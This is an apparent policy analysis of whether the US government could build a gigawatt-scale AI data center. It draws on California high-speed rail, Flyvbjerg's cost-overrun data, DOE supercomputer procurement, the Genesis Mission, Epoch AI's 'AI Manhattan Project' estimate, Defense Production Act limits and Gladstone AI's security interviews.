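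About 80 public and private bodies had the right to approve or permit some part of the work on 119 miles of line, according to the California High-Speed Rail Authority's *2026 Revised Draft Business Plan* (2026). These include railroads, utilities and local governments whose roads, pipes and wires cross the route. The authority wants binding deadlines for their reviews and the power to issue its own permits for work within its corridor. CalMatters' *California high-speed rail fails to accomplish most of its legislative goals* (2026) reports that most of the laws the authority sought in 2026 failed, and that legislators had already gutted Senate Bill 445, which would have eased permitting and land purchase for the state-funded project, after local governments and utilities opposed it.

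The California rail authority has received its money piecemeal, mainly from the state's auction of carbon emission permits. It used to get 25 percent of each year's auction revenue and now gets a fixed $1 billion a year through 2045. The legislature's committee says that amount is inadequate and that construction needs the cash sooner. KPBS (2026), a San Diego broadcaster, reports that the authority must finance up to $9.5 billion over the five fiscal years that begin in 2027. The project's inspector general warned that cash could run out as early as December 2027, according to CBS News' *California high-speed rail could run out of money by December 2027*. Streetsblog California's *The death of California high speed rail is greatly exaggerated again* (2026) disputes the gloomier readings of that warning, because loans or a private partner could keep crews working into 2028. Loans would add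 to the total cost, though.

Federal money proved unreliable, and the state and federal governments share the blame. The Trump administration withdrew about $4 billion. By then the state had twice missed deadlines for buying trains, according to CBS News' *What's behind the $4B cut in federal funding for California's high-speed rail?*. But the rail project's inspector general complained in a letter that the Federal Railroad Administration had mischaracterized the office's conclusions to justify the withdrawal (OIG-HSR, 2025). California sued, then dropped the case in December 2025.

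By mid-2026 builders had finished 61 of 92 structures and 81 of the 119 miles of guideway (the bed and viaducts that will carry the track). They had laid no track by early 2026. In August the authority still had no contract for trains, and it had cut its planned order from six to three. In June it approved a six-month agreement meant to lead to a private partnership (Devitt, 2026, *California bullet train preps private partner, OKs business plan*), but the Legislative Analyst's Office doubts that investors will take on revenue risk before trains run. The authority's chief executive, Ian Choudri, resigned on October 28 after a scandal over nearly $600,000 in questionable travel by consultants. His named successor is Joe Stephenshaw, the state's finance director (Yu, 2026, *California bullet train agency CEO resigns amid travel scandal*).

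An AI data center would avoid much of this because it stands on one piece of land. New Carlisle's 1,200 acres, for example, lie in a single county. But a new transmission line or gas pipeline to the site would cross many properties and jurisdictions, and could run into the same problems as the railway.

### Flyvbjerg's record of 11,000 projects

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often projects go wrong, since projects often become famous by going wrong. The largest body of evidence comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, an emeritus professor at Oxford who has collected data on projects for decades. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the actual and estimated costs of 11,011 public and private projects in 126 countries. It adjusts for inflation and uses the estimates decision makers had when they committed to build.

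In that sample, 5,596 projects went over budget, so about half did not. According to Flyvbjerg's 2023 book with Dan Gardner, *How Big Things Get Done*, only 8.5 percent of projects met both budget and schedule, and only 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits.

The differences between types of project are large. These are 12 of the 23 types in the 2026 paper:

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
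|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Mining | 886 | 27% | 17% |
| Oil and gas | 116 | 31% | 20% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
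| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

Flyvbjerg's explanation is modularity. The parts of a module are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to everything else, so a fault in one module stays there. A solar farm consists of identical panels, and a crew that has installed a thousand of them knows how the next thousand will go. A nuclear plant is closer to a single custom-made object, in which a change to one part affects many others. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) begins with a school-building program in Nepal and concludes more generally that a project that does not lend itself to modules, repetition and speed will probably run into trouble or fail.

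To test the idea, the 2026 paper puts solar, transmission, wind and pipelines in one group, "modular natives", and the other 19 types in a second. The modular group overran by 12 percent on average and the rest by 54 percent. The authors then fit a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities with rare, extreme values, to the projects with the biggest overruns. A parameter called alpha measures how quickly extreme cases become rarer. Its value was 2.63 for the modular group and 0.97 for the rest. In this model, if a project's cost has already passed some high multiple of its budget, the chance that it reaches twice that multiple depends only on alpha:

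```
chance of doubling again = 2^(-alpha)
modular group:  2^(-2.63) = 0.16
other projects: 2^(-0.97) = 0.51
```

When alpha is 1 or less, the model has no finite average, so the average of past overruns is a poor basis for a contingency fund. Real costs can't grow forever, because somebody eventually cancels the project. Since the paper measures overrun up to the day a project goes into service, it presumably excludes cancelled projects. That would leave out the Super Collider, as well as California's railway until trains run.

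### Objections to the database

The comparison between the two groups is weaker than it looks. The paper ranks project types by overrun and then classes the four with the lowest overruns as modular. It gives engineering reasons for the choice, but roads, in fifth place, did almost as well as pipelines and are classed as not modular. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects, and IT makes up just over half of the other group. Without IT, the paper's averages imply an overrun of about 33 percent for the remaining non-modular types, down from the headline 54 percent but still well above the modular group's 12 percent.

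An older dispute is about the starting point for measuring cost overruns. In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui criticized Flyvbjerg's earlier work on transport projects. They argued that measuring from the decision to build counts later changes in scope as overruns, and that the evidence did not support the charge that planners mislead the public. Overruns are much smaller when measured from the signing of the construction contract. Flyvbjerg replies that legislators commit themselves based on the early figure, so that is the one to check, and that contract prices can be low because bidders underbid. Flyvbjerg's baseline is more useful for a government deciding whether to pay for an AI site. But it does not show who was at fault, and part of an overrun may have paid for a bigger or better project.

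Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede several limits. There is no generally accepted measure of modularity. The solar, wind and transmission samples have fewer than 100 projects each, and only 141 of all the projects are Chinese. The researchers used only projects with good written records, which they think makes the results look better than the true average, since organizations that keep good records tend to be better managed. They ask others to repeat the test with new data. The ranking of project types seems more solid than the theory built on it, because new data probably wouldn't move nuclear plants above solar farms.

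Defenders of public projects point out that private ones overrun too, and the table supports them. Mining projects overran by 27 percent and oil and gas projects by 31 percent, although private firms carry out much of the world's work in both. Roads, which governments usually pay for, overran by 15 percent. The type of project seems to matter more than the owner, although the paper does not compare public and private owners within a type. Private owners do have one advantage that cost ratios don't measure, which is that a board can approve more money in a week, while the rail authority has to wait for the legislature.

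### How modular an AI data center is

The database includes no data centers, though Flyvbjerg and colleagues list them among the modular project types they would like to add. The racks are clearly modular, since factories build and test them and a 1 GW site holds more than 3,000 nearly identical ones. The halls are fairly modular too, with repeated designs used for the eight buildings at Abilene and the 18 in the first group at New Carlisle. Crusoe expected to finish Abilene in mid-2026 and will be roughly half a year late, a small delay compared with those of the projects above.

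Repetition lowers risk only after somebody has made the repeated unit work. The Super Collider also depended on thousands of repeated units, but its magnets had not yet gone through full production, so each design problem would have spread to all of them. Today's AI racks do work, but manufacturers replace them with hotter and denser models every year or two. A government that takes four years to plan a hall may find that the racks it designed for are no longer on sale. Its position would then be closer to EDF's with the EPR than to EDF's in 1980.

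In the earlier worked example, about $10 billion of the site's $31.7 billion cost went to land, buildings, cooling and utility works. If that part overran by 58 percent, like the average building project, the total would rise by $5.8 billion, or 18 percent. If it overran by 12 percent, like Flyvbjerg's modular group, the total would rise by 4 percent. The IT row in the table is probably a poor guide to the other $21.7 billion, because buying finished servers at a contract price is much simpler than replacing a government department's software. Prices can still change before the contract is signed, as they did when Bernstein cut its estimate for a Vera Rubin rack by 17 percent between June and October.

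Electric power is the least modular part, although Flyvbjerg and colleagues count substations and transformers as standard units. Transmission projects overran their budgets by only 8 percent, but that figure doesn't include delays. A substation can come in on budget and still sit unused for years while the utility studies the connection, waits for transformers or strengthens a line elsewhere on the grid.

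Overruns vary more among power plants. Fossil-fuel plants overran by 18 percent on average, and a developer can limit the risk further by installing many small gas turbines instead of one large plant. Solar farms have the best record in the database but need storage or backup to run a site around the clock. Nuclear plants overran by 120 percent on average, and if a government tied its AI site to a new reactor, the reactor would take several times longer to build than the data center.

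## Public supercomputers: what governments already build and run

Governments also buy and run supercomputers, which are much more like AI data centers than reactors or railways are. Three of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories house exascale supercomputers, which perform at least 10^18 calculations a second (one exaflop) in the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use to simulate weather, materials and nuclear weapons.

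The government owns the facilities and contractors operate them, as at the wartime plants. A partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a research nonprofit, manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Department of Energy. Commercial manufacturers design and build the computers.

### Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan

The contract dates, planned dates and prices below come from each machine's official announcements. The power figures come from benchmark runs for the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

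| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Argonne, Illinois | Lawrence Livermore, California |
| Contract announced | May 2019 | April 2015, revised in March 2019 | August 2019 |
| Price | over $600 million | over $500 million, as revised | $600 million |
| Planned delivery | 2021 | 2018, then 2021 | late 2022 |
| Reached one exaflop on the TOP500 | June 2022 | May 2024 | November 2024 |
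| In regular use | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Power | 25 MW | 39 MW | 30 MW |
| Share of a gigawatt | 1/40 | 1/26 | 1/34 |

Frontier stayed close to schedule despite pandemic parts shortages. El Capitan's first cabinets arrived in mid-2023, more than six months late, and the whole machine was not running until late 2024. It probably had to wait for its processor, which the chipmaker AMD launched only in December 2023.

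Aurora has the worst delivery record. Argonne first ordered a smaller machine for 2018, but Intel cancelled the processor it was to use, and the department rewrote the contract for an exascale machine due in 2021. Then Intel had trouble manufacturing its next generation of chips, which delayed Aurora's GPU by at least a year, according to Data Center Dynamics' *DOE confirms Aurora delayed, Frontier will be first exascale supercomputer*. The Department of Energy's *DOE Lands Top Two Spots on List of Fastest Supercomputers* (2024) lists Aurora at 1.012 exaflops in May 2024, when Frontier was already at 1.206.

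Together the three machines draw about 94 MW, roughly an eleventh of a gigawatt. The benchmark figures leave out much of the cooling, so a fairer comparison is that the machines draw about a ninth of the 833 MW of computing power in the earlier worked example. A single building at Abilene has about 103 MW of computing power, more than all three machines. The three contracts cost about $1.7 billion together, around 5 percent of the $31.7 billion in the worked example.

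### How the department buys a supercomputer

Laboratories begin buying a supercomputer years before it exists. In 2018 the three laboratories jointly asked manufacturers for proposals for Frontier and El Capitan, budgeting $400 million to $600 million for each. Such a request can contain dozens of pages of technical requirements, according to *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or* (Lockwood, 2024), a public response to the department's plans for AI computing. Glenn Lockwood left one of the department's laboratories and now works in the AI industry, so he knows both systems but is not neutral about them.

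The department also pays for part of the development. In 2017 its PathForward program promised six companies $258 million over three years if they covered at least 40 percent of the total cost. The funding gave the laboratories some influence over future chips. Lockwood argues that such funding no longer attracts AI companies, because the sums are small compared with private investment and come with reporting requirements and long negotiations over intellectual property.

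The department then signs a contract four or five years before the machine goes into use, according to Barb Helland, who ran its computing research program. 3DTested's *US Government's Aurora Supercomputer Delayed Due to Intel’s 7nm Setback* quotes her as saying, when Aurora was delayed, that some delay is to be expected that far ahead and that the department budgets extra time and money for it. Signing so early also means that a laboratory may depend on a chip its maker cannot yet produce.

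When the hardware arrives, the laboratory runs acceptance tests before it takes over the machine. Engineers check that every part works and that real scientific programs run at the promised speed, then keep the system busy for an extended period to see how often it fails. These tests protect the taxpayer, but they take months, during which the chips age.

Congress funds this work through annual appropriations. GAO found that the Department of Energy obligated $2.2 billion for exascale computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2020, an average of $440 million a year. This was by far the best-funded part of a national computing strategy that involved ten agencies. The agencies generally got no new money for the strategy's 2016 plan and worked on it through existing programs.

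The exascale program survived these annual votes, unlike the Super Collider. The program cost much less per year and delivered a usable machine before the next one was due. A gigawatt-scale cluster would cost about as much as 70 years of exascale spending at the 2016 to 2020 rate.

### The Genesis Mission and machines that vendors help pay for

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Department of Energy that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. According to the regional news site Teknovation.biz, Trump compared its urgency in the order to that of the Manhattan Project. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments in July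 2026. Even if all of it went to computers, it would buy only about a sixth of a gigawatt-scale site.

Much of it goes to research instead. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), published for the program's first anniversary, lists 297 projects at 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing resources from partners. Burt reports that Microsoft's contribution includes $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years.

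In a separate part of the program, the department announced new computers in October 2025, two for Oak Ridge with AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and two for Argonne with Nvidia and Oracle.

| | Lux | Discovery | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Argonne |
| GPUs | over 4,000, from AMD | AMD, number not announced | 10,000, from Nvidia | 100,000, from Nvidia |
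| Arrangement | AMD co-invests | competitive procurement | partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | partnership with Nvidia and Oracle |
| Promised | early 2026 | delivery in 2028, users in 2029 | first half of 2026 | no firm date |
| Latest known status | running (November 2026) | still to be delivered | in planning (June 2026) | in planning (June 2026) |

Lux is the only one of the four known to be running. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Lux would be deployed in early 2026. It was still under construction in July, according to StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*, and funded projects were expected to start using it in October. By mid-November it ranked 14th on the TOP500. Lux took about a year from announcement to operation, roughly twice as long as planned but far less time than Frontier took.

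Equinox has done worse against its schedule. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* promised that construction would begin immediately, and NVIDIA (2025) expected the machine to be available in the first half of 2026. At the end of June 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both Equinox and Solstice as in the planning stages. In November the department celebrated the deployment of its "first" Genesis supercomputer, Lux, so Equinox had probably not opened by then.

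Solstice would be the first of these machines comparable in scale to a private AI site. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, the Nvidia generation before Rubin, draws roughly 120 to 140 kW. With the same allowances for other equipment and cooling as in the worked example, 100,000 GPUs would need about 230 to 270 MW, or around a quarter of a gigawatt. At Epoch AI's rate, Solstice would cost $7 billion to $8 billion, more than the $5 billion Kratsios announced for all of Genesis. In an undated note, Lockwood found it unclear who was paying. Argonne has since answered another of his questions by placing both machines on its own campus, unlike the private AI campuses that companies want to build on leased department land.

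The Department of Energy is also buying computers for nuclear weapons work. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the weapons, plans two at Los Alamos, named Mission and Vision. HPE will build them with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to NNSA (2026).

### Who controls a shared machine

The Department of Energy paid for the exascale machines and decides who uses them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory operates Lux for the department but dedicates only half of the annual computing time to Genesis. It reserves the other half for paying users, including AMD, which will develop and test its own products on the machine and can bring in partners. Lux has 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node is a server with eight GPUs), and a partner must buy at least 175,000 for a six-month period, enough to run about 40 of the machine's 500-odd nodes continuously.

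AMD's money therefore let the government start sooner, in exchange for half the machine's time. Lockwood understands that AMD buys its hours from the laboratory roughly at cost, which would make AMD more like a guaranteed customer than an owner renting out the machine. The public terms are less clear about who holds legal title to the hardware or who would pay to replace it. AMD values the two Oak Ridge machines, Lux and Discovery, together at $1 billion of public and private investment, according to Fierce Network's *Here's why the US DoE is a hotbed of AI activity*.

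The split is reasonable for scientific research. It would matter more in a national AI project, where the government might want every chip for a single training run or want to keep other users off the machine for security. The government would then have to write a right to exclusive use into the contract before the equipment arrived, and a vendor would probably ask for much more public money in return.

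### Whether money or speed is the bigger obstacle

The national laboratories' record can be read as evidence that they know how to run leading supercomputers and lack only the budget for bigger ones. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has operated such machines since 2004. Its Titan was the first to use GPUs at scale, in 2012, and its Frontier was the first to reach an exaflop in high-precision arithmetic. In November 2025, three of the four exascale systems on the public list were American, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System*. A Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place from El Capitan in June 2026.

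The department's Office of Science, which funds Oak Ridge, Argonne and much of American physics, receives a little over $8 billion a year. A gigawatt-scale cluster would cost almost four times that. Even the smaller sums for Genesis have caused friction. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge, has had to deny that his office is diverting research funds to the program.

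Lack of money also leaves the department with little influence over suppliers. It used to be one of the most important buyers of advanced chips. According to *HPC In An AI World* (2026), an essay on scientific computing, AI data centers are now the largest buyers, and their needs determine what everyone else can get. In late 2024, Lockwood noted that four customers accounted for almost half of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, each buying more than the department's programs could.

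The other reading is that the department is too slow, and that a bigger budget would only buy larger machines that arrive late. The strongest support for this reading comes from Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA. GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster* quotes him saying in 2026 that federal agencies could no longer have a "five to seven year procurement cycle". Williams also called all federal AI spending a "rounding error" compared with industry's, so he believes both readings.

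Lockwood compares public supercomputing with industry. Oak Ridge took four years to get from Summit, its previous flagship, to Frontier, while Microsoft made a similar jump in less than two. The AI company xAI and Nvidia went from the first rack to the first computing job in under three weeks, though that excludes the time they spent on the building and its power supply. If the performance of leading AI machines keeps doubling every nine months, a computer designed to match today's leader but opened four years from now would have about a fortieth of the performance of the leader at that time.

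Some of the delay comes from governments ordering unusual products. Scientists have long relied on very precise 64-bit arithmetic, while AI companies want chips that do far more calculations at low precision. *Ride the Wave*, a paper on the future of scientific computing, warns that chip designers now design for the AI companies. Each GPU in Lux performs about 64 times as many operations per second at the 8-bit precision used for AI training as at 64 bits. A government building an AI cluster could buy the same products as everyone else, which would remove one reason for long specification and custom development.

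There is less evidence about staff. The laboratories' operators can pay more than the civil service scale because their employees do not work directly for the government, but they cannot offer shares in a fast-growing AI company. Lockwood says he left partly because the department had drifted away from the technology industry, and does not mention pay. He also thinks the laboratories reward the wrong work for this purpose, since their researchers advance by publishing papers and winning grants, while engineers at AI companies advance by making products work. This is one former employee's view, and is weak evidence of whether the laboratories could hire several hundred more engineers for a much larger site.

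Oak Ridge provides the best test, because it announced Lux and Discovery on the same day, with the same two main suppliers. Lux uses a chip that was already on sale, sits in an existing computing facility and was running within about 13 months. Discovery is going through the ordinary competitive process and will open to users in 2029. The comparison is imperfect because Discovery will be far larger and will use later chips. Still, it suggests that the long wait comes mostly from how the department chooses to buy machines, not from its staff being unable to install them quickly. Equinox shows that a partnership with a vendor doesn't guarantee speed.

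The laboratories have no experience building at the scale of Abilene, and neither money nor faster purchasing would give it to them. Lux probably draws around 8 MW, less than a hundredth of a gigawatt, and even the exascale machines did not require the laboratories to arrange a power plant or manage thousands of construction workers. According to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said that the government will not design or build the biggest new machines, and he wants it to work with the companies that do.

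## The proposal for a national AI project

Since 2024, several writers and one official commission have called for a federal program far larger than the national laboratories' supercomputers, usually as an "AI Manhattan Project".

The idea of a national AI project became widely known in June 2024 through *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that AI could become superintelligent, far surpassing humans at every task, before the end of the decade. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) summarizes his prediction that officials would then take up ideas that had sounded outrageous, including nationalizing the research. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general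 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026).

The Genesis Mission is probably the closest the government has come to acting on the recommendation, but it funds scientific research and shared computers rather than a race to AGI.

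In 2026 the debate turned toward public ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public hold half of each large AI company. Senior Trump administration officials held preliminary talks with firms including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit sharing, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalization. A stake would give the government income and perhaps votes, but would not result in a new site. Two House bills address the means of building sites. H.R. 5927 concerns power for critical AI projects, and H.R. 7688 would revise the Defense Production Act, but neither would set up a national project.

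### Epoch AI's estimate

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how large a single training run such a program could complete, given ample money and political support, with only physical limits to constrain it. They arrived at 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027. FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs, and 2e29 is a 2 followed by 29 zeros. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest model they knew of in July 2025.

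At its peak, the Manhattan Project spent 0.4 percent of US economic output in a year, which would be about $122 billion today. NASA spent 0.8 percent at the height of the Apollo program, equivalent to about $244 billion today. Berg and Ho assume spending at the Apollo level for three years. They start from the price of an H100, an older Nvidia chip, and expect each dollar to buy 30 percent more computing every year. They set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware.

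```
0.8 x (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) x $244 billion   = $779 billion of hardware at the starting price
x 2.2e10 FLOP per second per dollar      = 1.7e22 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision
x 2 for 8-bit precision, x 0.4           = 1.4e22 FLOP per second in practice
x 100 days (8.64 million seconds)        = 1.2e29 FLOP
```

The 0.4 is utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. If spending matched the Manhattan Project's share of the economy, the result would halve to 6e28.

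Berg and Ho's second estimate starts from Nvidia's sales. They value the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and project purchases of about $230 billion a year. Pooling all of it would give the project the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which they estimate could perform 3e29 FLOP in 100 days. They don't show how they calculated this, and using the precision and utilization from their first estimate gives about 1.9e29 FLOP, which is close to their headline figure.

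The power estimate is less reliable. Berg and Ho get 7.4 GW by assuming 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, 10 percent for cooling and losses, and chips that become 40 percent more efficient each year. But on the first two assumptions, 27 million H100s would draw 38 GW, and the efficiency gains would only cut that to about 18.5 GW. To reach 7.4 GW, they seem to have also multiplied by the utilization factor of 0.4, as if a chip doing 40 percent of its peak arithmetic used 40 percent of its power. Chips draw much of their rated power even while waiting for data. Epoch AI's later cost figure of $38 billion per gigawatt supports the higher estimate, since three years of spending at $244 billion a year would pay for about 19 GW.

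This affects Berg and Ho's conclusion that electricity would not be the bottleneck. They wrote that 8.8 GW of new gas plants planned for 2027 could supply the whole cluster. Alternatively, they wrote, the government could expand Abilene by diverting about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity, or a site at Homer City by diverting about 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. If the cluster needs 18.5 GW, the planned gas plants would cover less than half of that, and the diverted share would rise to about 10 percent in Texas and 29 percent in Pennsylvania.

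The other big assumption, made in the second route, is that one project would get nearly all the country's AI hardware, including chips that companies use to serve their customers. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. They concede that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that so much demand could raise prices, and that engineers need to do smaller test runs before a very large one, which takes time however many chips the project has.

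Private buyers have since supplied the money. Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, an annual rate of more than $460 billion worldwide. If only half of that came from chips for American sites, companies would already be spending at about the rate Berg and Ho projected. But nobody has pooled the chips, and a 7.4 GW project would need the equivalent of six Abilene sites, while an 18.5 GW project would need 16. The deadline is also now unrealistic for new construction, because a government that broke ground in December 2026 would have 13 months, and the first buildings at Abilene took 16. It could meet the deadline only by using sites that companies have already built or nearly finished.

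### What a president can do without a new law

Berg and Ho assume that the government could requisition power plants under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. The original act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse on June 30, 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025).

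The government's remaining powers are mainly to put its orders ahead of other customers' and to spend money. Under Title I, the president can require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them first, much as the Manhattan District's priority ratings did. A federal order for accelerators, turbines or transformers could go ahead of Amazon's or Microsoft's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

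The government still has to pay for what it orders, and it cannot use a priority contract to take chips that a company has already installed. It also has little direct power over factories in Taiwan, where Nvidia's main manufacturer does most of its chip packaging. H.R. 7688 would narrow Title I further by limiting it to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026.

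Title III lets the president lend, guarantee loans, buy goods and subsidize production, within financial limits. The president must notify Congress before loans or guarantees exceed $50 million in total, and purchases and subsidies above that amount need an act of Congress. The president can waive some of these conditions in a national emergency, but that doesn't provide more funding. The DPA's fund can carry over at most $750 million from year to year, about 2 percent of the cost of a gigawatt-scale site. The Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for DPA work in fiscal year 2027, almost enough for one site, but the largest items it listed were chemicals, minerals and munitions.

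Recent uses of the DPA are much smaller. Congress set aside $1 billion for it in July 2025, and the Department of Energy has drawn on that money for energy projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million for 13 coal plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for transmission in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. The transmission project is the most relevant to a data center because it should add 290 MW of capacity in two years. Several projects were in places with close congressional races, so a national AI project that relied on the same fund might face pressure to choose its site for political reasons.

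Most DPA powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. Trump invoked the act again in October to boost oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*), so Congress has probably extended those powers. The president can sponsor voluntary agreements, which let companies coordinate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, as The Conference Board explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the provision for these agreements as one of the act's four permanent sections. AI companies could use such an agreement to pool chips for a joint training run, but any of them could refuse.

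Agencies that Congress has authorized to acquire land can still use eminent domain much as the government did at Oak Ridge. The Constitution requires fair compensation for whatever the government takes, so seizing a finished data center would save time but not money. A 1952 Supreme Court ruling would also be an obstacle for a president who tried this without authority from Congress. The Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, even to keep them running during the Korean War.

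Declaring an emergency does not get around this, because it only activates powers Congress has already granted in other laws. On August 26, 2026, Trump declared an emergency over the security of the bulk-power system, the country's large power plants and high-voltage lines, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026). A separate law lets the energy secretary order plants to run and utilities to connect with each other during a power shortage, usually for 90 days at a time. These orders can keep an old coal plant open, but they are poorly suited to a site that needs power for years.

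States control much of the rest. State commissions decide what most private utilities may charge their customers. A federal priority order can move a transformer to the front of the factory's queue, but the power line that will use it usually still needs state and local approval. The New York pipeline has federal money and the administration's support, yet state officials oppose it.

Congress's control of spending is the firmest limit. Federal funding runs out on December 11, 2026, and Congress has not finished the annual spending bills. Senator Mike Rounds expects a stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A stopgap normally holds agencies at existing funding levels and excludes new programs (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*). The White House can request exceptions,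 as it has for $5 billion in missile defense funding. A national AI project would need a much larger exception or would have to wait for a full budget.

### Gladstone AI's interviews

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a consultancy. For their April 2025 report they spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, data center builders, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. They also toured a working AI data center with some of the former soldiers to look for weaknesses.

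One visitor described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion site. The site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris withheld the method, so readers can't check the estimate from their report. The attack would destroy equipment that has a waiting list of several years, which plausibly explains the long repair time. Harris and Harris estimate that protecting a site against it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

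Other weaknesses would cost far more to fix. One Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the small controller chips that manage servers, and many transformers contain Chinese parts. Spies can also reconstruct information from the electromagnetic signals and vibrations that computers give off. Defending against this requires changes such as keeping servers away from the building's walls, and several of the experts thought only a new building could meet the highest security standard. The AI chips would also need design changes. A project that followed this advice would lose some of the advantage of copying a proven hall and buying standard chips, and could suffer the same delays as the government's custom supercomputers.

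The interviews are more encouraging about electricity. Energy specialists said that a gas plant of several hundred megawatts takes five to seven years to build, but could take just over two without permitting and supply delays. Department of Energy staff told Harris and Harris in December 2024 that nobody could assemble more than 1 GW in one place within a couple of years, perhaps because the staff were considering only low-carbon power. Two people deploying gas turbines thought 3 to 5 GW was possible at one site, though even 5 GW is well short of 18.5 GW.

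Harris and Harris want the president to use the Defense Production Act to exempt secure AI sites from the National Environmental Policy Act, and they want limits on lawsuits. A White House official who had written such exemptions warned them that they can be hard to defend in court. Harris and Harris also report that Chinese interests secretly fund environmental lawsuits against data centers. Their sources for this are mainly unnamed former officials, so the claim deserves more caution than the engineering estimates.

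Harris and Harris recommend the Department of Energy as the lead agency but not as the operator. Most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that it could run such a project day to day. Private investors would keep paying for computing in return for a share of the profits, while the government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI. Harris and Harris want Congress to fund the federal share with "no-year" money, which agencies can keep after a fiscal year ends. That would protect the project from stopgap funding bills, but they acknowledge that Congress rarely agrees to it because doing so would give up some of its power over the budget.

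### Arguments over a national project

Berg and Ho's four- or fivefold gain from pooling chips is the clearest technical argument for a national project. But combining ownership does not put the chips in one place. The intelligence specialists Harris and Harris consulted thought even private fiber links between distant campuses would be too vulnerable, so a secure project would still need a huge new site. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects more broadly that competing firms find out which ideas work by trying different ones, while government ownership would require officials to choose. A single enormous training run would make that problem worse, because a mistaken design would waste most of the country's AI hardware for months.

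Harris and Harris argue for a national project mainly on security grounds. They consider the leading companies easy targets for Chinese espionage and think companies underinvest in protection because the damage would fall on the whole country. This is a good reason for federal security standards and funding but a weaker one for public ownership, since Harris and Harris recommend securing the private laboratories even without a national project.

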